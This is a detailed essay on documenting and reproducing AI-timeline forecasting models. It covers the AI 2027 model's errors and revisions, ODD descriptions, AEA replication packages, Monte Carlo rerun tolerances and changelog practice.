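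The changes, together with fixes prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group calls revisions of this size normal in a young field and rejects the verdict that the model was bad. The new median is well inside the original 80% range of October 2025 to 2039. But anyone who used the original probability for 2027 relied on a number nearly twice the corrected one.

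They also rejected the objection about the starting horizon. In their view, the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so someone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling to match. A system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would then need about 16 years for its next doubling, which removes the absurd result. The reply is coherent, but the program let users change one number without the other, and the April text had no warning about this.

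The broadest disagreement was over whether such a model should guide anyone's decisions. titotal wanted strong theoretical reasons or a good match with existing data first, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors answered that no data can settle when a far more capable AI will arrive, so the realistic alternative to a model with judgement-based inputs is judgement alone. They argued that people can't avoid making assumptions about the date, for example when deciding whether to go to law school, and that plans robust to uncertainty have to cover early arrival. They added that publishing the least bad model available lets critics find its errors, as titotal had done.

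This is a good defence of publishing the model, but it doesn't excuse leaving readers unsure which numbers came from data. In December 2025 the authors added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which would have been more useful when the model was published in April.

### An ODD entry for the time horizon method

A short description in the ODD format, based on the original program and Lifland's inputs, would have exposed many of these faults:

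| Element | Entry | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | Predict when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder internally. Run backwards, the model should reproduce METR's past horizons and the forecasters' estimates of past speedups. | The speedup formula fails the second test. |
| Entities, state variables and scales | One entity, the leading AI. One state variable, progress so far, in months at the 2024 pace. Steps of one day. | The program doesn't track the horizon during a run, so the graph was not a direct output. |
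| Process overview and scheduling | Calculate the progress needed for all doublings. Add the cost and speed adjustment. Advance daily at the current pace until progress reaches the total. Subtract the lead of internal models. | Even "exponential" growth is faster than exponential in calendar time. |
| Design concepts | Stochasticity: the program draws the type of growth, the first doubling time, the required horizon, the final speedup and both adjustments. Observation: the arrival date. | The 10% and the starting horizon have no range. |
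| Initialization | 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast as in 2024. | The 1.1 was an estimate relative to having no AI help, not relative to 2024. |
| Input data | None. | Nothing. |
| Submodels | Progress needed if doublings shrink: T₀(1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1, where n = log₂(required horizon ÷ 15 minutes). Speedup: m = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)ˣ, where x is the share of progress completed. Pace: (m + 1) ÷ 2. | The 45-month limit, and a speedup formula that Lifland didn't intend. |

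Lifland might still have copied the wrong speedup formula into the table without noticing. The test under "purpose and patterns" is safer because it compares the program with something outside it. The authors say they would have found the error if they had run that test before publication.

A matching entry for the benchmarks and gaps method would have made clear that "time horizon" there refers to the time top experts need, whereas METR measured less specialised people. The AI Futures Project estimates that this difference changes the figure by a factor of perhaps 5. titotal couldn't have known this from the April text and compared the method's curves directly with METR's data. Compiling a parameter table would also have required choosing a single range for the horizon needed to reach the method's first milestone. The April text gives 4 to 1,000 hours but its table gives 8 to 1,000, and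 the later corrections left both in place.

ODD would not have prevented the error in the graph's code, since the format covers models and not the figures that illustrate them. Checking that error required the plotting script. titotal could examine the simulation itself only because the GitHub account uvafan had posted its code in *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, with a separate script for each method.

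### Disagreements that documentation cannot settle

With Lifland's median inputs, the choice between constant and shrinking doubling times makes a difference of 36 months before speedups are applied, four times the effect of the speedup error. A complete description would have shown readers how much the result depended on that choice, but not which option was right.

AI 2027 argues that each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last, mainly because an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. It adds that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than going from one minute to two. titotal doubts both points, arguing that a system with a 1,000-year horizon would already be extremely powerful,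 and that longer tasks may be harder to learn because fewer worked examples exist. Even if the horizon must eventually become infinite, that doesn't establish when growth will start to accelerate or how sharply.

Past data can't settle the matter either. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agree that many curves fit and say they rely mainly on their conceptual arguments.

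Lifland also tested the 10% against his own intuition. Without seeing what his answers would imply, he estimated how much harder some increases in the horizon are than others. Comparing increases measured in hours with those measured in weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. No single percentage fits both, but he found no better curve that was equally simple, and he kept the same form in the next model, with a median of 8%. METR pointed out that this parameter has a large effect on the forecast.

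In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained the original 45–45 split. He had thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he knew of little evidence for it and others disagreed, so he gave the two cases similar weight. He now puts about 90% on superexponential growth. He still considers the method's two biggest limitations to be the shape of the curve and the wide disagreement over how capable an AI must be to automate coding.

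## Packaging code and data so that others can rerun the results

Because the code for the April 2025 simulation was public, titotal could test it, but the graph many people had seen came from a different script. Economics journals try to prevent this mismatch by asking for a replication package, which contains the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce everything in an article.

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review* and several other journals, has required a package of code and data for years. Its *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, covers papers with "empirical work, simulations, or experimental work", so it would cover a forecasting model even if most of the model's inputs were guesses. Authors have to provide the package before the journal accepts the paper, and the AEA's Data Editor checks it, partly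 by running the code.

### What the package contains

The AEA's policy follows the *Data and Code Availability Standard* (DCAS), a list of 16 rules that several journals share. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Launching DCAS* (2022), the founders were the data editors of the AEA, the Royal Economic Society and three other journals. They wanted the basic requirements to be the same across journals, though journals can still differ on details.

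The package starts with a data availability statement, which explains how someone else could get the data from each original source, including any restrictions, the likely cost and how long it would take. The AEA asks for this statement even when the package includes all the data, because a reader may need to check the copy against the original.

Authors supply both the raw data and the analysis data, which they produce by cleaning and combining the raw data. For a timeline model, METR's published time horizons would be raw data, and a table that keeps only the record-setting AI systems would be analysis data. Authors can leave out the raw data if a trusted repository already holds that exact extract under a permanent identifier. They can leave out the analysis data if others could regenerate it in a reasonable time.

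DCAS requires the code for every step from the raw data to the results, even if the raw data are confidential. It explicitly includes programs for simulation, for solving a model and for visualization, so the script that drew the time horizon graph on the *AI 2027* website would have belonged in the package.

A README file lists the package's contents, the software and hardware required, the expected running time and the steps for running the code. It also maps each program to the tables and figures it produces. An accurate map would have shown that the *AI 2027* graph didn't come from the simulation.

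The package also needs a licence, because putting code on a public website doesn't by itself give anyone permission to modify or redistribute it. The AEA requires a licence that lets others use all the files for replication, and encourages authors to allow wider use.

Finally, authors deposit the package in a trusted repository, either the AEA's own or another such as Zenodo. An ordinary GitHub page is less secure because its owner can change or delete it. Once the Data Editor accepts the deposit, it becomes the version of record, and a separate policy governs later corrections.

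### From emailed files to checked packages

The AEA lists five versions of its policy since 2005. Under the first, the AEA's *Previous Data Availability Policy*, authors emailed their files to the publications office after acceptance. They had to send the final dataset and the programs for the final models, but they only had to describe how they built the dataset. Rerunning the programs therefore might not reveal an error in the data preparation. The journal had also already accepted the paper, so it no longer had its main means of getting authors to fix problems with the files.

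In July 2019 the AEA moved the deadline to before acceptance. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (2019) also extended the requirement to the programs that turn raw data into final data. Authors now had to identify software versions, fix random seeds where appropriate and make clear where to find every table, figure and number in the text. The AEA's announcement (2019) added that the Data Editor's team would run the code where feasible. If the data were confidential, the team would look for a third party with access to run it. Each package would get its own DOI, a permanent identifier.

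The AEA's *Previous Data and Code Availability Policy*, which applied from September 2020 to January 2024, made a shared README template compulsory. It also required authors who couldn't deposit their files publicly to preserve them for at least five years.

The AEA's current policy, from 2026, strongly encourages the template but no longer requires it, although DCAS still calls for it. The policy also doesn't mention random seeds, which the Data Editor's guidance still covers in a README entry on "controlled randomness". Someone who followed only the 2026 policy for a Monte Carlo model could therefore overlook seeds, which are among the details that matter most.

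### Building a package step by step

The AEA Data Editor's *Preparing your files for verification* recommends starting when the project starts, and writing for a graduate student from another field who has none of the author's software or data. It suggests separate folders for data, code and results. For the three-input timeline model, the package could look like this:

```
README.pdf
LICENSE.txt
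data/inputs.csv
data/judgements.csv
code/run_all.py
code/config.py
code/01_simulate.py
code/02_report.py
results/runs.csv
results/summary.csv
results/arrival_dates.png
```

The master script, here `run_all.py`, runs the other programs in the right order. The Data Editor allows replicators to change a few folder paths but doesn't accept a package that requires them to type in numbers or edit parameter files to get the published results. For a forecast with several authors, the master script should therefore run each author's inputs. If Lifland and Jurkovic each have their own, it should run both sets, so that nobody has to work out which values belong to which published date. The package should still explain how to try other values.

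Next, the author records the exact version of every piece of software, because small updates can change results. In 2019, for example, the developers of R changed how its standard sampling function draws numbers, so the same seed gives different draws in older and newer versions. A list typed by hand tends to miss packages that other packages depend on, so *The README File* (2026), a guide from the German economics library ZBW, recommends tools that lock the whole environment, such as Conda for Python or renv for R. For complicated setups, it suggests a container, which bundles the program with the software around it. It also advises including copies of anything that comes from GitHub or a personal website, where legally possible.

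The README should then give the running time, because a replicator who has waited an hour needs to know whether the program is working or has frozen. INFORMS, which publishes *Management Science*, asks for an estimate whenever the code takes more than a few minutes. If one run of a model takes 2 seconds, 10,000 runs take more than five and a half hours. The author can add a 1,000-run test, which takes about 33 minutes, and state its expected result.

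The program should write every published number to a file, including numbers that appear only in the text. Authors often copy these by hand and forget to update them after the last change to the code. Corrections after publication create the same risk. On 8 January 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project corrected two comparison graphs in its announcement of the AI Futures Model, along with the text that described them. If one script produces all the numbers and graphs, rerunning it shows everything that a correction affects.

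The map for the three-input model would be short:

| Published result | Program | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Single run with median inputs: 28 months | `02_report.py` | `summary.csv`, row 1 |
| Median of the simulations: 32 months | `02_report.py` | `summary.csv`, row 2 |
| Probability within two years: 37% | `02_report.py` | `summary.csv`, row 3 |
| Graph of arrival dates | `02_report.py` | `arrival_dates.png` |
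| All-things-considered forecast | None | `judgements.csv`, entered by the forecaster |

The inputs and result of each run are also worth saving, in this case in `runs.csv`. Even 10,000 runs make a small file, and a reader can use it to calculate a probability that the author didn't publish.

Before uploading the package, the author reruns everything on a clean computer and checks that the results are numerically identical.

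### How closely a Monte Carlo rerun should match

A rerun can be expected to give identical results only if it uses identical random draws. ZBW recommends setting the seed once, in a central configuration script. The programs then have to run in the same order, since each one continues the sequence of draws where the last one stopped. Adding a new uncertain input can also shift every draw after it. If several processors share the work, the order may vary from one rerun to the next. Giving each simulation run its own seed, derived from the main seed and the run's number, keeps its draws the same whatever the order.

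The Data Editor's guidance doesn't say how much difference is acceptable when the seeds differ, but the author can calculate it. If a model gives an event probability p and the simulation has N independent runs, the standard error of the estimate is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

For a probability of 25%, this is about 0.4 percentage points with 10,000 runs and 1.4 with 1,000.

It would be a mistake to use that figure directly as the tolerance, because the published number contains sampling error as well. If both simulations have the same number of runs, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large. About 95% of faithful reruns should fall within 1.96 of these larger standard errors:

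| Runs in each simulation | Standard error of one result | Standard error of the difference | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 100,000 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

If the published probability is 25.0% and both simulations have 10,000 runs, a rerun that gives 26% is fine, but one that gives 27% needs an explanation. If the author rounded the published figure to a whole number, the tolerance should be half a percentage point wider.

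Someone who checks 20 probabilities from a faithful rerun should expect about one to fail this test by chance. They could use three standard errors instead of 1.96 to make false alarms rarer, which at 10,000 runs widens the tolerance to 1.8 points.

Forecasters usually publish dates as well as probabilities, and the same method works for dates if they are compared by percentile. With 10,000 runs in each simulation, the rerun's median date should fall between the 48.6th and 51.4th percentiles of the original results, and its 90th percentile should fall between the 89.2nd and 90.8th. Late dates can be far apart, so even these narrow ranges can allow noticeably different dates. In Lifland's August 2026 forecast, the 40 percentage points between the median and the 90th percentile cover almost 41 years. If a simulation had a tail like that, two faithful runs could put the 90th percentile a year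 apart.

A wide tolerance also hides real errors. With 1,000 runs, a coding mistake that moves a probability from 25% to 27% would usually go unnoticed. Halving the tolerance takes four times as many runs, so detecting a shift of half a percentage point would take nearly 60,000 runs in each simulation.

A drawback of fixing the seed is that an author can try several and keep the one with the most convenient answer. With 1,000 runs and a true probability of 25%, someone who tried 20 seeds would typically see estimates from about 22.5% to 27.5%. Reporting the results for a few other seeds, or using more runs, removes most of the suspicion.

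For some models, a random seed isn't enough to reproduce the results. GATE, for example, uses an optimizer, a program that adjusts investment step by step until it can't find a better plan. Epoch AI warns that GATE's predictions may contain optimization errors. A package for such a model should therefore include the optimizer's starting point, settings and stopping rule, along with a check that it reached a stable answer.

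### What the public AI models release

The repository for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* has some of what a package needs, but the way it handles inputs is a serious weakness:

| Element | What the repository provides |
|---|---|
| Code | Public, with a README that recommends not looking at it because it needs cleaning up |
| Inputs | An online spreadsheet, which users copy, edit and make public |
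| Software | A command that sets up the environment |
| Instructions | A command for each type of analysis |
| Random seed | Not stated in the README |
| Running time | Not stated in the README |
| Map to published results | None in the README |
| Fixed releases | None |

Anyone who can edit an online spreadsheet of inputs can change the model's results without changing the code, and the repository would not record the change. The *Journal of Political Economy* asks authors to state the version of a dataset and the date they accessed it, where applicable, which is useful for such sources. Saving the published inputs as a text file next to the code is safer still.

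The instructions are otherwise quite good, and the spreadsheet even has a tab for correlations between inputs. There is a warning that the code is untidy, but that is no reason to withhold it, since a replicator mainly needs code that runs and gives the published numbers.

For GATE, Epoch AI provides a paper, an interactive website and detailed documentation. The documentation links to a notebook for one estimate, the size of the largest training run, but not to a repository for the model. It also gives two default values for relative risk aversion, which affects how much the model's households save. The value is 1.45 in the table but 1.5 in the explanation below it. The difference may be rounding or a leftover from an earlier draft, but someone rebuilding the model needs to know which value the program used, and a parameter file would show that. Epoch AI has published code for other projects,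 including the program behind an earlier interactive timeline model.

The AI Futures Project directs people who want to try its model to an interactive website, where they can replace the authors' guesses with their own. This is the easiest way to see how an assumption affects the results. But the website changes with the model, so it can't replace a package, even when the code is public. A reader who wants to check a number from December 2025 needs the code, inputs and settings from that date.

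METR's simpler model has only eight parameters, but the text of its description isn't enough on its own to rebuild the model exactly. The description gives the equations and ranges and names a notebook with more detail. The program draws each input from a triangular distribution, which is defined by a lowest value, a highest value and a peak, but the text omits the peaks. One of the most influential inputs, which controls how quickly software improvements get harder to find, ranges from 0.3 to 1, so its average could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77, depending on the peak. METR found that setting this input to 0.9 moves the forecast from 2032 to about 2034, so the choice of peak could plausibly shift the forecast by months.

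These groups publish most of their forecasts themselves, so no journal editor can delay a release until the code runs. They could still adopt the AEA's rules, since the AEA encourages other institutions to copy and adapt its wording. A colleague who didn't write the code could partly fill the Data Editor's role if required to reproduce every number on a clean computer before publication.

### Inputs that are judgements or private estimates

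The AI Futures Project grounds only some of its model's parameters in data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The replication package should include these guesses as raw data, in a file with one row for each forecaster and input. Each row should contain the details from the model's parameter table, including the exact question asked. Asking three colleagues for a number is a small survey, and DCAS already requires authors to provide survey questions when they collect their own data.

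The package also needs the code that turns each answer into a probability distribution. A forecaster's low, middle and high values don't specify a distribution until someone decides what "low", "middle" and "high" mean. In the Full Takeoff Model, they mean the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If another modeler treated the low and high values as absolute limits, the extreme dates would disappear from the forecast.

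Individual answers are more useful than an average. In the April 2025 model, Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was about 250 hours of work and Lifland's was about 20,000. Their arithmetic mean is 10,125 hours, but their geometric mean, which averages the number of doublings, is about 2,236. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, choosing one mean over the other moves the milestone by almost 10 months. A reader who has both answers can calculate this difference and combine them another way.

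Private information is harder to package. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. He was explaining his all-things-considered forecast rather than the model's output, so the secrecy didn't prevent anyone from rerunning the model. A forecaster in this position can publish the final number, state that private information influenced it and, ideally, give the number they would have chosen without it.

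If the program itself uses a private figure, such as an AI company's unpublished test result, the AEA's rules for confidential data are a good guide. Authors still publish all the code, explain why the figure is missing, name its source and a contact, and keep the figure for at least five years. The AEA generally doesn't accept a promise to provide data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets it. It also asks whether they can show the data privately to the Data Editor or another outside replicator, and a forecasting group could make a similar arrangement.

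The public package can contain a made-up value in place of the private one, so that the program still runs. The README should clearly label the made-up value and list which published results depend on the private one. Publishing the forecast under both values would also show how much the substitution changes it.

That last step can reveal the private input. Suppose that today's time horizon is private in the three-input model, but the 4-month doubling time and the 2,048-hour requirement are public. From a published result of 24 months, anyone can work out that the milestone is six doublings away and that the private horizon is 32 hours. Reporting just that the milestone is less than three years away would reveal only that the horizon is above 4 hours.

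## Recording each revision in a changelog

A replication package preserves one release of a model. When the next release gives a different date, a changelog, which is a dated list of changes written for people to read, lets readers see what changed faster than comparing two folders of code. Software projects commonly keep a changelog, and economists who update a published package must keep one. The AI Futures Project has recorded its revisions in blog posts, a comment thread and notes on an old web page, so anyone who wants the whole history has to assemble it from those sources.

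### The software convention

Keep a Changelog is a set of guidelines that began in 2014 and reached version 2.0.0 in June 2026. Every version of a project gets an entry with its release date, and the latest entry comes first. Within an entry, authors sort the notable changes under six headings, most of which suit a timeline model:

| Heading | When to use it | Example from a timeline model |
|---|---|---|
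| Added | The project has a new feature | A second way to set the requirement for the milestone |
| Changed | Something that worked as intended now works differently | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, instead of the same time |
| Deprecated | The authors will soon remove a feature | A notice that the next release will drop the RE-Bench step |
| Removed | The feature is gone | The release without the RE-Bench step |
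| Fixed | Something was wrong and is now correct | "One year of work" now means working hours, not clock hours |
| Security | The change closes a vulnerability | Rarely needed |

For a forecast, the most important distinction is between "Fixed" and "Changed". A revision belongs under "Fixed" if it corrects a bug, so that the modellers never intended to publish the old number, and under "Changed" if it replaces a deliberate choice with one they now think is better. The speedup formula in the April 2025 model was a bug, because Lifland had intended a different one, so its correction belongs under "Fixed". The 10% reduction per doubling was deliberately given no range at first, so adding one belongs under "Changed".

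None of Keep a Changelog's six headings suits new evidence. A METR measurement of a new AI system, for example, neither adds a feature to a forecasting model nor fixes a bug in it. Keep a Changelog discourages extra headings but allows them where a project needs them. A forecasting model probably needs two: "Evidence" for new data, and "Judgement" for estimates that a forecaster has reconsidered. Otherwise both kinds of revision would go under "Changed".

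Authors also label a change "Breaking" if it could cause trouble for existing users, and they state which parts of the project they promise to keep stable. In a software library, these might be the commands that other programs rely on. In a forecast, authors should keep the meaning of the published number stable: which event it refers to, what it assumes about the world, and whether it is a mode, a median or something else. If any of these changes, readers can't compare the old date with the new one, and authors should warn them in the changelog.

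The guidelines advise against pasting in the list of commits (the individual saved edits to the code) because most of them don't matter to users. But leaving out notable changes is also a serious fault, because readers assume a changelog is complete, and a partial one can mislead them as much as having none.

Release notes announce a single release and describe its main changes, while a changelog covers every version in one file. The AI Futures Project's quarterly posts are closer to release notes. In April 2026, for example, the project explained the main changes in the text and put some adjustments to Kokotajlo's takeoff inputs in a footnote. That is reasonable in an announcement, but someone tracing a change in the takeoff forecast could easily miss the footnote.

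### The AEA's revisions policy

Economics has stricter rules. Under the AEA's July 2022 *Policy on Revisions of Data and Code Deposits*, authors can't replace a published package. If they change anything, the repository creates a new version, V2 or V3, and links it to the earlier ones. The AEA may withdraw a package containing material that infringes someone's privacy, copyright or data agreement, but the repository still lists the file names.

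Authors may change only the files that need changing, and must list every change since the version of record in either a file called `CHANGES.txt` or a "Changelog" section near the top of the README. In the policy's short sample changelog, the author simplified the code and improved the instructions in V2 without affecting the results, then in V3 added data that the provider now allows others to see, which makes three more figures reproducible.

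The policy separates minimal changes from substantive ones. Minimal changes include clearer documentation and any modification that doesn't affect how the package computes the article's tables and figures. Substantive changes include any modification that could change a table or figure, and any new data or code, even if it makes the results easier to reproduce.

After a minimal update, the new version becomes the version of record, and the AEA redirects the link on the article's page to it. After a substantive update, the link stays on the old version, even though this makes an important correction less prominent. The link is meant to take readers to the files behind the published numbers, and a substantively updated package might produce different numbers.

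The boundary is not always clear. The V2 in the policy's own sample could arguably go in either category, because simplifying the code could change the results even if it turns out not to. For a Monte Carlo model, a sensible rule is to treat any edit to the simulation as substantive until a rerun with the same seed gives identical output. The author should do the rerun, because the Data Editor reviews updates but usually can't check them as thoroughly as a first submission.

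The AEA Data Editor's *A short example of how to update a replication package* follows one case. The journal published the article and its package in April 2020. Later that year, a replicator who had access to the data told the author about several small problems, including some missing files. The author contacted the Data Editor in January 2021 and published V2, with a changelog, in October 2022. V1 is still available, with a banner that directs readers to V2, and the article still links to V1.

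Nothing was lost, but the update took 21 months from the author's first message. No banner appeared until V2 existed, so anyone who downloaded the package before then could have run into the same missing files. A list of known problems attached to V1 would have warned them. Keep a Changelog recommends noting known problems on the version they affect and moving them to "Fixed" once they are solved.

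If an error materially affects an article's conclusions, the AEA Data Editor directs people to submit a comment to the journal rather than quietly update the replication package. A forecasting group that publishes its own work has no journal to receive such comments, so its changelog has to cover serious corrections too. Like the AEA, it should list every change, however small, that could alter a published number. For other changes, such as a new website layout, it can follow the software rule and list only what matters to readers.

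### Epoch AI's chip estimates

Epoch AI's *Changelog* for its estimates of AI chip volumes shows how short a good entry can be. On 23 March 2026, Epoch AI reduced its estimate for Trainium2, a chip designed by Amazon, from about 2.5 million units to about 1.4 million. It had inferred the old estimate from deployments at Project Rainier, one of Amazon's computing projects, and based the new one on volumes that Amazon had disclosed. The three-sentence entry gives the date, both numbers and the reason for the change. Anyone who had used the old figure in a model of computing growth could see that it was almost 80% higher than the new one.

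An entry from 29 January covers TPUs, Google's AI chips. After feedback from experts, Epoch AI assumed that new generations had replaced old ones sooner, and it lowered its estimates of the profit margins of Broadcom, Google's supplier. The estimated number of chips rose by about 5% and their total cost by about 3%, but their computing capacity rose by 36%. Because the entry reports all three figures, readers can see that the revision matters little for counting chips but a lot for estimating how much computation is available for training AI.

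According to the same entry, the program for Nvidia's chips had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than Epoch AI intended, which made the estimated number of chips too low. Correcting the prices pushed the estimate for H100 and H200 chips above the number Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had started.

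Nobody could have discovered this by comparing the old and new totals. The entry also shows that Epoch AI adjusted the prices to fit Nvidia's disclosure, so agreement with that disclosure is no longer independent evidence that the prices are right. The entry's only fault is that this information appears under "Code refactoring", which normally means reorganising code without changing what it does, so a reader interested only in the estimates might skip it.

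### The AI Futures Project's revisions in one table

The following table combines the AI Futures Project's revisions into one changelog, oldest first. SC stands for superhuman coder and AC for Automated Coder. The medians are Lifland's unless another name is given, because he supplied inputs for every version. "Horizon" and "gaps" refer to the two methods in the April 2025 model.

| Release | Event and assumptions | Structure | Inputs and data | Medians |
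|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC, with no deliberate slowdown | First version, with two methods | First set of inputs | Horizon: August 2027. Gaps: December 2028. All-things-considered: 2030 |
| 7 May 2025 by its label, online on 8 June | Same | Software research has diminishing returns. The chance of shrinking doublings rises with the time horizon. The 10% reduction gets a range | Software's share of progress rises from 50% to 55% and gets a range. New projections for staff and computing power | Horizon: August 2027 → February 2029. Gaps: December 2028 → March 2030 |
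| December 2025, corrections to the old model | Same | Correct speedup formula | None noted | SC about 9 months later than with the bug |
| December 2025, AI Futures Model | AC, with no agreed assumption about slowdowns | New model, which includes computing power for experiments and AI's skill at choosing research directions | Slower growth in staff and computing power. New estimates for the time horizon trend | Model: late 2030. All-things-considered: mid-2032. No earlier AC median |
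| April 2026 | Same | None announced | METR's revised data and results for three more AI systems. Shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo lowers the required horizon | Early 2032 → mid-2030. Kokotajlo: late 2029 → mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AC, if progress is as fast as is technically feasible | Coding uplift and revenue join time horizon as ways to set the requirement. Better software takes effect only after a training run | Lifland raises two inputs for AI's research skill. Brendan Halstead adds his own inputs | All-things-considered: mid-2030 → January 2030 |

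The table stops at August 2026. The group updated its forecasts again that November, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

The records behind this table vary in quality. Lifland and Jurkovic kept the April 2025 medians beside the May ones, and Lifland listed seven changes to the model with a link to the code edits. They even noted that, four days after publication, they had changed the upper end of his all-things-considered range from 2050 to after 2050. But the December corrections are spread across a very long page in about a dozen notes, and the explanation of the speedup bug appears twice.

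One of those notes describes a mistake that Lifland identified, though he did not publish a corrected forecast. He had estimated how long it would take to make a capable AI cheap and fast enough by considering speed and cost, when he should have considered speed and the number of copies. His median for this step was 6.9 months, but the corrected reasoning gives 1.9 years from one set of data and 0.7 years from another. This known problem with the April model would be easier to find in a list.

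The "before" figures in April 2026 also do not clearly match those from December. The AI Futures Project wrote that Lifland's median had been early 2032, but in December he had given mid-2032. It gave Kokotajlo's earlier median as late 2029, but in December the model had produced 2029 with his inputs and he had moved his own forecast to 2030. Rounding or a small unrecorded revision could explain both differences. Specifying the kind of median and repeating the exact figure from the previous release would have prevented this confusion.

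Two copies of the December release announcement differ on how far the forecast moved. In one, the new model predicts full coding automation about three years later than the old model did, and in the other, three to five years later.

The forecast date on a model's website can also change when the model doesn't. The interactive version of the AI Futures Model originally opened with Lifland's inputs, and several newspapers reported the result as Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project then made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, as it explained in January 2026. A visitor who returned after the switch would have seen a different forecast even though neither man had changed his mind. A changelog should therefore also record changes to the default display.

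### Two changes of meaning

The first four rows of medians can't be treated as a single series, because the forecast event changed in December 2025 from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, a somewhat less demanding milestone. With Lifland's inputs, the December model had a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder and about 2032 for the superhuman coder.

The change of milestone makes the revision look well over a year smaller than it is. The original time horizon method had a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder. Comparing this with the new model's date for the Automated Coder gives a delay of a little over three years, but comparing the two models' dates for the superhuman coder gives about five.

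The assumptions behind the forecasts also changed. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe, no major supply chain disruption and no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves. But they said their all-things-considered forecasts also accounted for geopolitics and the wider economy, so it was not entirely clear whether these assumptions applied to those forecasts.

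The AI Futures Model was less clear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but in August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters hadn't thought much about this and that some had explicitly assumed the opposite. It decided that from then on, all its forecasts would be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

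The three-input model shows how much such a decision can matter. Its simulations have a median of 32 months. Suppose a forecaster accepts the model but also believes there is a 20% chance that governments will permanently stop progress before the milestone. The forecaster's probability of reaching it by a given date is then 0.8 times the model's probability, so it passes 50% when the model's probability passes 62.5%, at 40 months. If the forecaster switches to a forecast conditional on no such stop, without changing any beliefs, the median moves from 40 months to 32 and the probability of arrival within two years rises from 30% to 37%.

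This could have caused some of the movement in August 2026, since any forecaster who had been allowing for slowdowns would have stopped doing so. The group described its new timelines as slightly shorter but didn't identify which forecasters had previously allowed for slowdowns, so outsiders can't tell whether this contributed.

The group argues that a conditional forecast is more informative than one that guesses how severe a slowdown might be. That is reasonable, particularly for readers who want to know what a proposed slowdown would achieve. However, someone who wants the most likely actual date has to allow for slowdowns separately. The group also edited its supplementary materials to match the new policy. Anyone who now uses them to interpret a forecast from December 2025 may find an assumption that not all of the forecast's authors shared. Under the AEA's rules, the old text would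 have remained available alongside the new text.

### The cost of an unannounced update

The second version of the AI 2027 timelines model is labelled 7 May 2025, but it didn't appear on the website until 8 June. Eleven days later, titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), noting that most of it was already written when the site changed. Lifland apologised for "quietly updating" the forecast and said the group intended to announce the change soon.

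By then, titotal and the authors were partly discussing different models. titotal objected that the 10% reduction per doubling had no range, which was true of the April version but not the new one. titotal also objected to the roughly 40% probability that doublings would shrink. In the updated program, the probability of eventual shrinking was about 90%, although it often began later. titotal added a section on the update but didn't give a full verdict, because most of the new equations and parameters had no written explanation yet.

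The most serious misunderstanding concerned the speedup formula, which titotal had tested by running it backwards. Lifland replied that he and Kokotajlo hadn't had the chance to examine that part of the critique closely and probably wouldn't, because it was mostly about the original version. But as titotal had pointed out, the new program still included the old formula. That formula contained the bug that made the median about nine months too early.

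A changelog showing that the update kept this formula would not have exposed the bug directly, but it would have given the authors less reason to set the criticism aside, and they might have found the error months earlier.

The confusion extended to the team, since Kokotajlo hadn't yet reviewed the updated model in depth or taken it into account in his own forecast when Lifland replied. Lifland's list of changes is more thorough than most, but it was easy to miss in an appendix to a page that people had little reason to read again. Adding a dated notice at the top of the page and messaging known critics would have taken almost no effort.

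### Keeping the record up to date

The information for a good changelog often exists already. Here is how an entry for August 2026 might look, with a "Judgement" heading added to the standard ones:

```
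## 2026-08

Event: Automated Coder (AC)
Lifland's all-things-considered median: mid-2030 -> January 2030

### Added
- Two more ways to set the requirement for AC: coding uplift and revenue.
- Inputs and forecasts from Brendan Halstead.

### Changed
- **Breaking:** All forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is
  technically feasible. Do not compare them directly with earlier ones.
- Better software now takes effect only after a training run. This makes
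  takeoff somewhat slower.
- The model no longer assumes that AI has no effect on today's rate of
  progress. Keeping this assumption would have made AC arrive too early.

### Judgement
- Lifland raised two inputs for AI's research skill (2.1 -> 2.3 and
  3.7 -> 4) because of unpublished tests by P-Zero Research.
- Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before he chose his
  uplift inputs.
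```

All of this information comes from the AI Futures Project's own post, where it is scattered across the introduction, appendix and footnotes. The post lists the change to the old assumption about today's rate of progress among "various minor code changes". The change is substantive by the AEA's definition because it can alter the forecast. It belongs under "Changed" rather than "Fixed" because the assumption was a deliberate approximation that became less accurate as AI improved. A complete entry would also state how far each change moved the median.

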